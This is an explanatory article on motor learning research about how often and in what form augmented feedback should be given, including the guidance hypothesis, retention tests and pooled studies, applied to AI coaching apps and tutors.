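# AI feedback that builds skill rather than dependence: what motor learning research shows

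## What is feedback, and how is lasting skill measured?

Motor learning is the process by which practice improves movements such as typing, walking after a stroke or sinking a putt, and the field that studies it has the same name. Learners need feedback, which is information about how their last attempt went. A teacher, a measuring device or an AI system can supply more of it than the learner's own senses do. This extra feedback usually helps while the learner is receiving it, but it may not produce lasting skill. Researchers had ways of testing whether it does long before AI coaches existed.

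Suppose a golfer practises putting at home with a phone app that gives her feedback on every putt. According to its app-store listing, one such app, *SureStreak Putt*, reports the ball's start direction and speed, the putter face angle and the stroke tempo right after each putt. She hits fifty putts, and by the end most of them stop close to the hole. The next day she plays a round with her phone switched off. How much of her improvement remains?

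### The kinds of feedback

She feels the putter meet the ball and watches the ball roll past the hole. This is intrinsic feedback, which comes from her own body and senses. The phone adds augmented feedback, which is information about an attempt that comes from outside the learner. The two can overlap. On an open green she can see that the ball stopped short, so a voice announcing "short" adds nothing, but she probably can't see that the putter face was two degrees open. Experimenters studying augmented feedback therefore often have to block intrinsic feedback. Yamaguchi, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of Self-Controlled Feedback on Motor Learning*, had people putt at a target three metres away and put up a partition one metre in front of them so that they couldn't see where the ball ended up.

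Those golfers could get knowledge of results, which is augmented feedback about the outcome. The experimenters told them, for instance, that a putt had scored six points and lay to the upper right of the centre. Knowledge of performance is augmented feedback about how the learner made the movement, such as "your elbow dropped". The putting app gives some of both, since start direction and ball speed describe what the ball did, while face angle and tempo describe the stroke. A golfer given only knowledge of results has to work out what she did wrong. The review *Perception, assessment, and coaching* reports that conventional camera-based rehabilitation systems mostly supply knowledge of results, such as a repetition count or an overall score, and that research is moving towards knowledge of performance, such as how well the joints line up. It found little controlled evidence directly comparing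 the two.

Feedback also differs in timing. Concurrent feedback comes during the attempt, such as a tone that sounds while the putter drifts off line. Terminal feedback comes after the attempt, such as the spoken comment that the golf app *Swing Coach* plays after each swing.

Feedback also varies in how often it is given. Marschall, Bund and Wiemeyer, in *Does Frequent Augmented Feedback Really Degrade Learning?*, use definitions from a 1984 review by Salmoni, Schmidt and Walter. Absolute frequency is the number of times the learner receives feedback, and relative frequency is that number divided by the number of attempts. If the phone comments on 10 of the 50 putts, the absolute frequency is 10 and the relative frequency is 20%. Our golfer's relative frequency was 100%. A teacher with thirty pupils in a gym can't come near that figure, but an app reaches it by default. The guidance hypothesis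 is the claim that frequent augmented feedback improves performance during practice but weakens later performance without it. Schmidt and Shapiro, in *Optimizing Feedback Utilization in Motor Skill Training*, had already reported signs of such over-reliance to the US Army in the mid-1980s.

### Performance and learning

The worry about dependence only makes sense if doing well in practice and learning are different things. *Learning Versus Performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015) defines performance as what an observer can measure during or right after practice, which fluctuates for many temporary reasons. It defines learning as the relatively permanent change that lets someone still do the thing later and in new circumstances. Researchers can't observe learning directly, so they have to infer it from later performance.

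Performance during practice and lasting skill can differ in either direction. In a 1969 experiment by Stelmach, described in Soderstrom and Bjork's review, people practised climbing a ladder. One group rested more than it practised, and the other practised more than it rested. The rested group climbed more rungs during training, but after a delay the other group had caught up, so fatigue had hidden some of its learning. Some ways of practising have the opposite effect, raising scores on the day but lowering them later. Soderstrom and Bjork add that learners tend to judge how much they have learned by their practice scores, and can end up preferring the worse method. For example, a golfer may like using a phone that helps her putt well tonight, even if she learns less with it.

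### The standard experiment

To separate the two, most experiments on feedback use the same basic design, as in the putting study by Yamaguchi and colleagues. Twenty-eight adults who had never done the task first took a pre-test of ten putts without knowledge of results, to check that the groups started level. They then practised fifty putts in five blocks of ten, and the two groups' feedback conditions differed only during this practice. Twenty-four hours later, everyone repeated the pre-test as a retention test, again without knowledge of results.

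Removing the feedback for everyone matters because any difference in scores then has to come from something the two groups carried over from practice. If the groups kept their own practice conditions, the scores would also reflect the help each group received during the test.

Retention and transfer tests are both given without augmented feedback. A retention test uses the task that people practised, while a transfer test changes it. In *Reinforcement learning in motor skill acquisition*, people practised tossing bean bags at a target three metres away. About a day later, they threw ten from three metres to test retention and ten from four metres to test transfer. Schmidt, Lee and colleagues, in *Fundamental distinctions and definitions in motor learning*, treat the two tests as nearly the same, since both measure whether an acquired capability persists. For a golfer who practises on a living-room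 mat, the transfer test may be the one that matters, because real greens differ from the mat.

Waiting a day before testing helps because a test ten minutes after practice still picks up temporary effects, such as tiredness or a correction that is fresh in the mind. Memory also seems to need time to settle, a process called consolidation. *A Single Bout of Exercise Improves Motor Memory* found that hard exercise around the time of practice made no significant difference on a test one hour later but did help long-term retention. The same paper cites a review by Kantak and colleagues of 41 motor learning studies that ran both an immediate and a delayed test. In 19 of them, the groups differed significantly only on the delayed test. Kantak and Winstein (2012), in *Learning-performance distinction and memory processes for motor skills*, concluded that delayed retention or transfer indicates learning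 better than performance at the end of practice does.

A delayed test still measures performance on one occasion. Schmidt and colleagues point out that someone who slept badly or is nervous may do poorly without having forgotten anything. This is one reason to compare groups and not read much into one person's result.

### Yoked controls

Some feedback schedules let learners choose when to get feedback, which also affects how much they get. Suppose a golfer may ask for her result whenever she likes, and she asks after putts 2, 7, 15, 28 and 41. That is 5 requests in 50 putts, a relative frequency of 10%. If she later beats someone who heard the result of every putt, the reason might be that she chose when to get feedback or that she got a tenth as much.

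A yoked control removes the second explanation. The experimenter pairs her with a partner who gets the result of his own putts 2, 7, 15, 28 and 41, whether he wants it or not. Both have a relative frequency of 10%, on the same attempts, but only she chose when to get feedback. Yamaguchi and colleagues built their comparison this way, and their self-directed golfers asked for feedback about five times in fifty putts on average. A yoked control can't show why choosing matters. People may like being in charge, or they may ask when the answer is useful to them, while the partner gets it at moments that were useful to somebody else. The same method works for software that adapts its comments to the learner. Researchers can give one person's schedule to another and see whether the adapting made any difference.

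### Hedges' g

Studies measure skill in points, grams, centimetres or seconds, so researchers need a common unit to compare them. The usual one is Hedges' g, the difference between two group means divided by their pooled standard deviation (how widely scores vary within the groups). It includes a slight correction because small samples tend to overstate the difference.

In *Effects of self-control of feedback timing on motor learning* (2025), people squeezed a cylinder to try to match a target force that changed every ten seconds. During practice, one group of 14 saw their force drawn live over the target line, while another 14 saw the same picture only after each trial. The group with the live display made the smallest errors in practice. A week later, when no one had a display, its average error was 11.0 grams (standard deviation 5.7), compared with 6.7 grams (3.6) for the group that had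 seen the picture after each trial.

The difference is 4.3 grams. With groups of equal size, the pooled standard deviation is the square root of the average of 5.7² and 3.6², or 4.77, and 4.3 divided by 4.77 is 0.90. The statistics tutorial *Standardised Mean Difference* corrects this by multiplying it by 1 − 3/(4 × df − 1), where df is the total number of people minus two. Here df is 26, so the multiplier is 0.97 and g is 0.88.

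The groups ended up a little under one standard deviation apart (g = 0.88). If errors follow a bell curve, a randomly picked member of the better group would beat a randomly picked member of the other about 73 times in 100. Researchers often call anything above 0.8 "large", but Daniel Lakens, in the textbook chapter *Effect Sizes*, calls such labels arbitrary and advises against them. A g can also be large because the difference is large or because the people in the study were unusually alike. With only 28 people, the estimate is imprecise, and its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.1 to 1.6.

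How informative a g is depends on the test behind it. *Effects of AI-based real-time feedback on students’ motor-skill performance* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) pooled 11 studies of AI feedback on movement in physical education and found an average g of 1.48, far larger than the grip result. Results varied so much that the review's predicted range for a new study runs from −1.04 to 4.00. All the pooled scores measured performance at the end of the intervention. Among the 18 studies in the wider review, He and colleagues found only one with a clear delayed retention test, after four weeks, and none with an identifiable transfer test. The average of 1.48 therefore shows how well students performed at the end of the intervention, but is very limited evidence of what they kept.

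### What counts as dependence

The golfer does not necessarily depend on her phone just because she putts worse without it. Suppose she averages 8 points a putt with the phone on and 6 the next day with it off. We can't tell from that 2-point drop alone whether the phone did her any harm. That depends on how she would have putted the next day if she had practiced the same fifty putts with less help, or none.

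If comparable golfers who practised without a phone also average 6, the phone gave her a temporary lift and did her no harm. If they average 5, she is better off for having used it, despite the drop. If they average 7, the phone has left her a point worse than she could have been. Dependence here means being less able to perform without the system than one would have been after the same practice with less of its help, or none. A golfer who scores 6 both with and without the phone is therefore also dependent if comparable golfers who practised without one average 7.

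*Divergent effects of pitch feedback on online and offline motor sequence learning* gives a real example of the harmless kind. People learned a sequence of movements while hearing tones, and the group whose tones matched the movements gained an advantage in training. On a later retest without tones, that advantage had vanished, and the three groups did not differ significantly.

Measuring dependence takes a comparison group, ideally a randomly assigned one, because no one can practise the same fifty putts twice, once with help and once without. The definition specifies "the same practice" to isolate the effect of the help, so it leaves out any benefit from practising more. People who enjoy an app may hit two hundred putts instead of fifty, and they could learn more overall even if they learned slightly less from each putt.

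### AI coaches and AI tutors

From here on, "AI coach" means a system that measures movement with cameras or sensors and gives feedback on it, like the golfer's phone. An "AI tutor" helps with school, programming or other mental work. It is usually built on a language model, which is software that can write replies after training on enormous amounts of text.

The coach reports on a movement that the learner has made or is making, but it can't take the putt for her. Even if its advice is bad, the golfer still swings the club fifty times and feels each stroke. The main risk is that she stops paying attention to what she feels. An AI tutor can do the task itself, so a student can ask for the solution to an equation and copy it down without attempting anything. Relative frequency is also harder to define for a tutor, because one request may bring a hint and the next a finished answer. Lasting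 skill can still be tested in much the same way, by taking the tutor away and setting an exam, as researchers did in a trial in school mathematics.

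## Why might feedback that improves practice weaken the skill?

The guidance hypothesis includes several explanations of how frequent feedback might weaken a skill. A golfer whose phone comments on every putt might stop noticing her own mistakes, try to correct errors that were only chance, or learn to putt with the phone's comments as part of the skill. Experiments can test each explanation. Some researchers doubt that frequent feedback is harmful in general. They think its effect depends on how hard the task is for the learner, or on where the feedback directs her attention and whether it encourages her.

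### Why more feedback looked better

For decades, experiments seemed to show that more feedback was better. According to Schmidt and Shapiro, people reliably improved faster during practice when they got their results more often or more precisely. In 1958 Edward and Ina Bilodeau found that people's improvement at simple positioning movements depended on how many times they heard their results, not on the share of attempts that got feedback. Researchers commonly assumed that people learned nothing from an attempt without feedback.

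In their 1984 review, Salmoni, Schmidt and Walter objected that almost all these experiments had measured people only during practice, while they were still getting feedback, which shows performance but not learning. The reviewers found a few experiments that had tested people on a later day without feedback, and in those the ranking reversed. People who had heard their result after 10% of attempts made larger errors in practice than people who heard it every time, but smaller errors on the later test.

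Schmidt and Shapiro point out a flaw in even those few experiments. Every group heard ten results, so the 10% group made a hundred attempts and the 100% group made ten. The 10% group may have done better because it practised ten times as much. When Schmidt and Shapiro gave two groups 102 attempts each, one with feedback on every attempt and the other with feedback on a third of them, the difference two days later was not significant, so the early evidence for the hypothesis was weak.

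As early as 1959, the British psychologist John Annett reported that people learning to press with a set force did well while they could watch a live reading of their force, but got worse once he took the reading away.

Few researchers tested for this. Schmidt and Bjork (1992), in *New Conceptualizations of Practice*, point out that learning theorists of the 1930s and 1940s carefully separated lasting habit from momentary performance, but that the field mostly ignored the distinction after the late 1950s. They suspect this was partly because researchers compared the mind to a computer, which has no obvious counterpart to a memory that is strong but temporarily hard to reach. Trainers can also miss the distinction, because they watch trainees practise but often never see them do the job months later, and may be judged on how well practice goes. In one study of keyboard training, trainees most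 liked the schedules that taught them least.

"Guidance" describes the useful part of feedback, steering the learner towards the right movement. In a 1991 chapter, Schmidt argued that frequent feedback does harm by provoking short-term corrections that don't help and by blocking mental work the learner would otherwise do, and that the two might act together. Schmidt and Bjork also consider whether the feedback becomes part of the task.

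### Losing track of one's own errors

Our golfer strikes a putt and feels something slightly wrong in her hands. If she has to wait to find out what it was, she may try to work it out, and over many putts she can learn which feelings go with which misses. If the phone reports an open putter face within a second, she doesn't need to work it out. Schmidt and Bjork suggest that frequent feedback keeps learners from processing the sensations of the movement itself, so they are worse at detecting errors when the feedback stops.

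If this is right, people who practised with constant feedback should drift away from the target on a test without it, and not notice. Schmidt and Shapiro saw hints of this in a task where students had to move a slide along a track in exactly one second, reversing direction twice. Some students saw their time after every attempt, and others saw a graph of their times only after every 5, 10 or 15 attempts. On a test two days later with no times shown, students who had seen their times after every attempt or every 5 tended to get worse as the test went on, while those who had seen them after every 15 tended to improve. This difference in trend fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.08).

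A second prediction is that learners who judge their own errors should depend less on feedback. In 1978 Hogan and Yanowitz asked some people to guess their error after each attempt, before hearing the true figure. On a test without feedback straight after practice, the guessers' performance hardly declined, while everyone else's errors grew. But the guessers kept guessing during the test, so the benefit may have come from that rather than from anything they had learned.

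Schmidt and Shapiro tested the effect of guessing during practice separately from the effect of guessing during the test. Sixty-four students made 120 attempts and heard their time after each one, and half of them had to guess it first. In the tests, some students from each half guessed and some didn't. Ten minutes after practice, neither kind of guessing made a significant difference, and the students who had guessed in practice had slightly larger errors. Schmidt and Shapiro still describe their work on guessing as offering some support for a link between error detection and retention, but the ten-minute result doesn't support that link.

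### Correcting noise

Nobody can make exactly the same movement twice. Suppose the golfer's aim is right, but her putts scatter by a few centimetres either way. One putt misses to the left by chance, the phone reports it, and she aims a little further right. Her next putt has its usual scatter plus the error she has just added. If she does this fifty times, she never repeats a stroke often enough to settle on one. With feedback on one putt in five, she would have fewer chances to make this mistake.

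This explanation predicts that people who get feedback on every attempt will be less consistent, both in practice and afterwards. Schmidt and Shapiro's slide experiment is a fair test of this because they measured consistency separately from bias (how far a person's average is from the target). In practice, the times of students who saw every result varied by 30.8 milliseconds, compared with 26.0 to 28.5 for students who saw results in batches. Two days later, the figures were 24 and 21. Both differences were in the predicted direction, but neither was significant. The groups did differ significantly in bias, and the students who had seen their results in the largest batches had the least.

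In this experiment, constant feedback seems to have left people's aim off target without making them much more erratic, which fits poor error detection better than over-correction. But this was a single experiment with 18 people in each group, and the movement was simple enough to learn in one session. Over-correction may matter more in skills where people's attempts naturally vary a lot.

### Feedback as part of the task

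The third idea is that the golfer gets better at putting with a phone, which is not quite the same task as putting without one. When she switches the phone off, she has to do something she hasn't practised. She may have learned to wait for the phone's voice before deciding what to change.

In that case, her skill should return as soon as she has the phone again. People who practised with feedback on every attempt should do better on a test that also gives feedback on every attempt, because only they practised under those conditions. Carolee Winstein and Schmidt ran such a test in 1990. One group had feedback on every practice attempt. The other had faded feedback, which was given on every attempt at first and then less often, covering half the attempts overall. The faded group did better even on the test with feedback every time. Schmidt and Bjork conclude that matching practice conditions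 to the test is not the only thing that matters, and perhaps not the main one. They think it matters more whether practice exercises the mental processes the test requires. A learner who sometimes has to judge a putt for herself is practising something she will need on the course.

People probably do learn a task together with the information that comes with it. *An extended challenge-based framework for practice design in sports coaching* (Hodges and Lohse, 2021) describes an experiment in which people practised an aiming movement for a long time without being able to see, and then did worse when they could. This is hard to explain unless they had learned the movement as something done without sight. Winstein and Schmidt's result doesn't rule the idea out, because their faded-feedback group had received plenty of feedback during practice, so feedback on the test wasn't new to them. But the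 idea can't fully explain why constant feedback hurts, since the group that practised with it should then have done better than the faded-feedback group on a test with feedback.

### Does it depend on the task and the learner?

All three mechanisms assume that the golfer could work out what went wrong without the phone's feedback. A complete beginner may not be able to. She feels the stroke and sees the ball go wide, but doesn't know which of the many things she did caused the miss.

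Guadagnoli and Lee (2004), in *Challenge Point*, built this into a general framework. They distinguish a task's nominal difficulty, which is the same for everyone, from its functional difficulty, which depends on the person and the conditions. A three-metre putt has the same nominal difficulty for a beginner and a professional, but its functional difficulty is far higher for the beginner. They also borrow the idea from information theory that a message carries information only if it reduces uncertainty. A professional who already knows that she pushed the putt learns nothing from a phone app's comment that she did. A beginner could learn a lot from the same comment, but she can take in only so much at once.

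As functional difficulty rises, performance in practice gets steadily worse. Learning improves at first, because there is more to find out, then declines when the learner can no longer use the added information. The difficulty at which learning peaks is the optimal challenge point. Guadagnoli and Lee predict that people learn most from frequent or immediate knowledge of results when the task is hard, and from less frequent or less immediate feedback when it is easy.

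Hodges and Lohse use the example of a long jumper. A novice varies a lot from jump to jump and doesn't know what a good jump feels like, so a coach can help by tracing a poor result to one fault in the take-off. An experienced jumper gets little new information from another ordinary jump, so the coach might make practice harder by varying the jumper's approach distance. The coach should also hold back comments on where the jumper's foot landed, because in competition she will have to judge that herself.

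The framework's weakness is that it doesn't specify where the peak lies. Hodges and Lohse accept that no simple percentage of successes is best for everyone. After almost any experiment, a defender could call the task hard if frequent feedback worked better, or easy if sparse feedback did. To test the framework properly, researchers would have to rate the difficulty before they saw the results. If beginners and experts practised the same putt and both learned more from feedback on one putt in five, that would count against the framework.

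In 2002, Gabriele Wulf and Charles Shea raised a related objection to the evidence itself. Much of the research on practice used movements like the slide on its track, which involve one part of the body moving in one dimension and can be mastered in a single session. Complex skills such as skiing involve many joints at once and take days or longer to learn. Wulf and Shea argued that simple tasks leave learners with attention to spare, so making practice harder helps, whereas a complex skill can already take up all of a beginner's attention. In that case, feedback that reduces the demand may improve learning as well as performance during practice. The golf app is somewhere in between, since a putt is a small movement but still involves the shoulders, arms and hands. Critics could fairly say that this argument, like the challenge point framework, needs a measure of complexity that doesn't depend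 on how the experiment turned out.

### What the feedback makes the learner attend to and feel

The accounts so far treat feedback as information, but it also directs attention. Wulf, Chiviacowsky and colleagues (2010), in *Frequent External-Focus Feedback Enhances Motor Learning*, suggest that frequent feedback harmed learning in earlier experiments because it kept drawing people's attention to their own bodies. They call this an internal focus, as opposed to an external focus on the effect of the movement.

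In one study, 48 children aged 10 to 12 learned a soccer throw-in. After every throw or every third throw, depending on the group, the experimenter chose one of eight comments, based on what most needed work. Half the children heard comments about their bodies, such as that the back should be arched, and the others heard versions that didn't mention the body, such as to "produce a 'C'" at the start of the throw. On tests without feedback, immediately and a day later, the group that had heard the second kind of comment after every throw showed the best form of the four groups. Among the children who heard comments about their bodies, the frequency of the comments made no difference.

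Neither result is what the guidance hypothesis predicts. In an earlier experiment, children learned the same throw better with comments after every third attempt, but these children, who heard the same comments about their bodies, did not. However, each group had only twelve children, and some of the rewording was slight. For example, "feet should remain on the ground" became "the sneakers should remain on the ground", which seems unlikely to have changed much in a child's mind.

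Feedback can also encourage or discourage. In their 2016 OPTIMAL theory ("optimizing performance through intrinsic motivation and attention for learning"), Wulf and Rebecca Lewthwaite proposed that people learn movements better when they expect to succeed, have some choice in how they practise, and attend to the effect of the movement. On their account, better motivation improves learning itself, as well as making people practise for longer. One possible reason, according to Hodges and Lohse, is that rewards during practice seem to help the brain consolidate a movement afterwards, probably through the chemical messenger dopamine.

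The motivational account and the guidance hypothesis lead to different choices about which putts to comment on. If feedback works only by informing, the golfer should hear about her bad putts, where she has most to correct. But if it also encourages her, she could learn more from hearing about her good ones, even with the same number of comments. Hodges and Lohse recommend commenting on good attempts when practice is hard and errors are common.

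The table applies these accounts to a golfer whose phone comments on every putt, first as a beginner and then as an expert. Some entries extend the original proposals, because the guidance hypothesis and OPTIMAL theory distinguish little between beginners and experts, and Wulf and Shea wrote more about complex skills than about expert learners.

| Account | Novice | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance hypothesis | Useful at first for finding the right stroke; weakens unaided putting if it continues | Weakens unaided putting, unless she already judges her own errors well |
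| Challenge point framework | Helps learning, because the putt is hard for her | Adds little; rarer comments or harder putts teach more |
| Complex-skill objection | Helps learning if the stroke takes up all her attention | Harms learning once the stroke leaves her attention to spare |
| OPTIMAL theory | Helps if the comments encourage her and concern the ball or the target | The same |

### How often should practice succeed?

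The challenge point framework implies that people should fail fairly often, while the motivational account suggests that failing too often will discourage them. Van der Kooij, van Mastrigt and colleagues (2026) tested both ideas in *Enforcing a high success percentage interferes with reward-based motor learning*. They expected people to learn more at 50% success and to be better motivated at 80%.

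Visitors to a science museum, aged 7 to 58, drew circles on a tablet as noses for a cartoon bear, with the drawing hand hidden behind a curtain. The target size was twice that of the circles they had drawn in their first five attempts, but nobody told them this. Their only feedback was whether the bear looked happy or sad after each of 80 circles. For one group, the bear was happy whenever a circle's error was smaller than the median of that person's last ten errors. The other group had a looser limit, meant to let about 80% of circles pass. The first group succeeded 49% of the time and the second 72%.

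By the last five circles, the group aiming at 50% was drawing noses 52% bigger than at the start, and the group aiming at 80% was drawing them 40% bigger. The goal was 100% bigger. The two groups improved at significantly different rates (p = 0.02). The group that failed more often also experimented more. After a sad face, its members typically changed the size of the next circle by 23%, compared with 19% in the other group. After a happy face, both groups typically changed it by 12%.

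One reason, from information theory, is that a yes-or-no signal carries the most information when the two answers are equally likely. Each face carries one bit at 50% success but only about 0.72 bits on average at 80%, because the person expects a happy face. The looser limit in the group aiming at 80% also allowed misleading praise. People started with an error of 1.0 on the researchers' scale, and this group's limit averaged about 1.12, so the bear could smile at a circle that was further from the target than the person's first ones.

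The experiment provides little evidence about task difficulty, because everyone drew the same circles towards the same goal and only the standard for praise changed. It doesn't test the guidance hypothesis either, since both groups got feedback after every attempt. The assignment to groups was also imperfect, because 102 of the 134 people in the group aiming at 50% had taken part in an earlier study, in a different season.

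The expected gain in motivation at 80% didn't appear. Both groups scored 3.8 out of 5 for enjoyment and wanting to play again, and about 60% of each kept drawing when they were free to stop. People who failed more felt more nervous and slightly less competent. The task lasted only about five minutes, which may be too short for failure to become discouraging, and the researchers measured motivation with two questions.

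The experiment also had no retention test. Van der Kooij and colleagues measured learning while the bear was still reacting to every circle, the kind of evidence Salmoni, Schmidt and Walter objected to in 1984. Van der Kooij and colleagues note that repeated reward may itself help people retain a movement, so the group that succeeded more often could catch up or do better on a later test without the bear.

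## Does less frequent or fading feedback improve lasting skill?

If the guidance hypothesis is right, a phone that gives the golfer feedback on half her putts should leave her a better putter than one that gives feedback on all of them. Experiments around 1990 found this kind of benefit, and textbooks came to present less frequent feedback as a basic principle of teaching. Other experiments found no difference or the opposite effect, and reviews that pooled the results found little or no average benefit. Most of the experiments were too small to detect a modest benefit, however, so their failure to find one is only weak evidence against it.

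### The experiments behind the principle

Carolee Winstein and Schmidt's 1990 experiments used a lever task that Schmidt and Shapiro describe in their report to the Army. People moved the lever with the right arm to copy a curve on a computer screen, matching the timing of its three changes of direction. Afterwards, the computer drew their movement over the target curve to show where the two differed, and could add an overall error score. People took longer to master this task than the slide task in Schmidt and Shapiro's other experiments.

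In Winstein and Schmidt's first experiment, people who had feedback on every attempt learned at least as much as people who had it less often. The researchers then tried the faded schedule, with feedback on half the attempts overall. On a test without feedback a day later, the faded group was more accurate than a group that had feedback every time. Marschall and colleagues estimated the faded group's advantage at 0.67 standard deviations, based on 58 people. If the groups were equal in size, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1 to 1.2, so the true advantage could be tiny or very large.

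The faded group had less feedback in total and got most of it early, and either difference could have helped. Testing whether fading itself matters requires comparing it with the same amount of feedback spread evenly through practice. Chen's doctoral thesis, *High Contextual Interference and Reduced Frequency of Knowledge of Results (KR)*, made this comparison with a task in which people timed a response to varying signals. Evenly spread feedback on 30% of attempts gave the best retention and transfer, evenly spread feedback on 70% of attempts gave worse retention, and fading had no special advantage. Dunham and Mueller also tested fading, on a simple task in 1993, and Marschall and colleagues count Dunham and Mueller's result among those that did not confirm the guidance hypothesis.

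A second way to give feedback less often is summary feedback, in which the learner makes a set of attempts and then sees all the results together. J. J. Lavery tested this in 1962 with summaries of twenty attempts. People who received the summaries did worse during practice than those who got each result immediately, but better on a later test without results.

Schmidt, Young and colleagues (1989) ran the slide experiment, in which 72 students saw graphs of their times, to find the best length for a summary. Based on the guidance hypothesis, they expected a middle length to work best. Learners would depend on a summary given after every attempt, and a very long one would give them too little guidance while they practised.

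During practice, students who got longer summaries made larger errors. Their average bias was 22 milliseconds with a graph after every attempt, 32 with a graph after every 5, 48 after every 10 and 52 after every 15. Ten minutes later, on a test without graphs, the groups did not differ significantly. Two days later the order had reversed, and bias ran from about 26 milliseconds in the 15-attempt group to about 51 in the group that had seen a graph after every attempt. This difference was only just statistically significant. (Schmidt and Shapiro's text assigns the 26 and 51 millisecond figures to the opposite groups, but their description of the trend and the 1989 abstract both support the order given here.)

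The longest summary worked best, although a middle length was expected to. Two other experiments did favor a middle length. Schmidt, Lange and Young reported in 1990 that people learned more from summaries of five attempts than from longer or shorter ones, and Gable, Shea and Wright reported in 1991 that summaries of eight attempts worked better than summaries of one or sixteen. Under Guadagnoli and Lee's challenge point framework, the best length could change with the difficulty of the task. But Marschall and colleagues list these two experiments as having only 30 and 24 people, divided among several groups, so chance could easily have affected which length came out best.

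Summary feedback also includes every result, and every student in the slide experiment eventually saw all of their times. If the effect is real, it supports delaying the golfer's results until she has hit a batch of putts, not giving her fewer results.

The strongest kind of help keeps the learner from making the error at all. In physical guidance, a person or device moves the learner's limb to the right place or stops it there, as when a golf teacher holds a pupil's wrists through the stroke. In *Effects of physical guidance and knowledge of results on motor learning*, Winstein, Pohl and Lewthwaite (1994) had people practise movements to a target with either physical guidance or knowledge of results. For each kind of help, one group received it at high frequency and another had it faded.

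The group with frequent physical guidance retained the skill worst of the four. On the transfer test, the two high-frequency groups were the least accurate. Marschall and colleagues, who list 20 participants for the experiment, calculated that reduced feedback put learners 1.20 standard deviations behind during practice and 0.82 ahead later.

This is good evidence that physical guidance can interfere with learning, and it applies most directly to robots that move a patient's arm. It is weaker evidence that giving people information about their results does the same. People who had heard their results frequently did worse on the changed task, but they were not among the worst on the task they had practised. Unlike physical guidance, a phone that reports the angle of the putter face lets the golfer make the error and feel it first.

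### Results that went the other way

Schmidt and Shapiro's own comparison of feedback on every attempt with feedback on a third of attempts found no significant difference after two days. A third group made only 34 attempts and got feedback on all of them, so it heard as many results as the group that got feedback on a third of 102 attempts. If people learned nothing from attempts without feedback, as researchers had once assumed, these two groups should have performed alike. Ten minutes after practice, the group with only 34 attempts was the least consistent of the three. The 68 attempts without feedback therefore seem to have taught people something, although this difference was no longer significant two days later either.

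In 2010, Wulf and colleagues cited four experiments in which reduced feedback had helped learning and six that had failed to replicate the finding. In one of the six, *Frequent feedback enhances complex motor skill learning* (Wulf, Shea and Matschiner, 1998), people practising slalom-type movements on a ski simulator learned more with frequent feedback. In a 2004 review, Wulf and Shea found little evidence that people become dependent on feedback given after every attempt.

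The 2010 experiment on children's soccer throw-ins only partly supported the same conclusion. Two judges scored the form of each throw out of eight. On the transfer tests, where the target was closer than in practice, children who had received feedback after every throw, worded to avoid mentioning the body, scored 5.95. The other three groups scored between 5.05 and 5.30. On the retention tests, from the practised distance, the groups did not differ significantly. The groups did not differ in accuracy on any test, which makes sense because the children could always see where the ball landed.

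An earlier experiment on lofted soccer kicks gave some support to Wulf and colleagues' explanation that frequent feedback hurts by drawing attention to the body. Among people who heard comments about their bodies, those who heard them after a third of kicks learned more than those who heard them after every kick. Among people who heard comments about the ball or the kick's effect, those who heard them after every kick learned more, but that difference was not significant.

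The explanation now looks weaker because the estimated benefit of focusing on a movement's effect has shrunk. In *Reporting bias, not external focus*, McKay and colleagues (2024) pooled the experiments and adjusted for reporting bias, the tendency for significant results to be published more often than others. They found that telling people to focus on a movement's effect made little or no difference on average, though results varied across settings for reasons they could not identify.

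The effect of frequent feedback may depend on the skill and the learner. Wulf and Schmidt proposed that reduced feedback helps people learn the pattern of a movement but can hurt their learning of its scale. In golf, the pattern would be the rhythm of the stroke and the scale would be how hard the golfer hits. *Reducing Knowledge of Results about Relative versus Absolute Timing* tested this idea by giving feedback on pattern and scale separately. Age may matter too. Wilkes and others based a study of throwing on earlier findings that children with cerebral palsy benefit from less frequent feedback, while typically developing children don't.

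### An experiment on golf putting

The experiment closest to our golfer's situation is in McKay and Ste-Marie's *Autonomy support and reduced feedback frequency have trivial effects on learning* (2020). McKay's doctoral thesis, *An Evaluation of the Autonomy Support Predictions and Recommendations in OPTIMAL Theory* (2020), describes it more fully. Fifty-six people with little golfing experience putted from 1.83 metres towards a spot on an indoor green. A curtain hid the ball's path, so they depended on the experimenter to tell them where it had stopped.

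Everyone made fifty practice putts in ten blocks of five. Half the people heard the result of every putt. The other half heard the results of 25, on a faded schedule modelled on Winstein and Schmidt's, with about four results in the first block, three in each of the next four, two in each of the four after that, and one in the last. Half of each group also chose the colour of their golf balls, to test OPTIMAL theory's idea that choice helps learning. The next day everyone putted without feedback, first to the same spot and then to a more distant one.

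The table shows how far from the spot the balls stopped, in centimetres. Each figure averages the results of people who chose their ball colours and people who didn't.

| | Feedback on every putt | Faded feedback on half |
|---|---|---|
| Before practice | 52 | 36 |
| Last five practice putts | 22 | 23 |
| Next day, same spot | 31 | 33 |
| Next day, farther spot | 47 | 54 |

The faded group did not overtake the other group the next day, although the guidance hypothesis predicts that it would. If anything, the group that had heard every result stayed ahead. Its overall advantage just reached statistical significance after adjusting for starting scores (p = 0.049), which neither the guidance hypothesis nor OPTIMAL theory had predicted.

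McKay distrusted this finding because the people assigned to hear every result had, by chance, started out much worse, and the adjustment for starting scores worked in their favour. McKay therefore recruited 16 more people, using a procedure that steered each one towards a group where they would even out the starting scores, and the advantage was no longer significant (p = 0.265). Adding people after seeing a result is usually bad practice, because researchers can stop when they like what they see, but here it was done to check a surprising finding.

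These golfers couldn't see where the ball stopped, and their putting improved sharply as soon as they began getting results, which suggests that they needed the feedback. That makes it hard to defend the guidance hypothesis here by arguing that people only become dependent on feedback when they can't get the information any other way.

The word "trivial" in the title describes the average difference, but the experiment can't show that the true difference is that small. On the same-spot test, the two groups of 28 differed by less than 2 centimetres, or about 0.12 standard deviations in favour of feedback on every putt. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.4 to 0.6, so a moderate benefit from either schedule would fit the data.

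### Pooling the experiments

Marschall and colleagues combined 40 studies that compared feedback on every attempt with a reduced schedule. They were testing for a reversal effect, in which people who get less feedback do worse in practice but better on a later test. The averages at first seemed to show this effect. Reduced feedback lowered performance in practice by 0.21 standard deviations and raised it by 0.22 on tests at least a day later, and both differences were statistically significant.

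Marschall and colleagues still declined to call the reversal a general phenomenon, partly because another 44 studies had not published enough statistics to go into the average, and these had mostly failed to find a reversal. Among the included studies, 15 confirmed the predicted benefit on a late test and 10 did not, compared with 4 and 19 among the excluded studies. Marschall and colleagues also calculated that adding three studies with no effect would push the average below 0.2, which they treated as the smallest effect worth counting.

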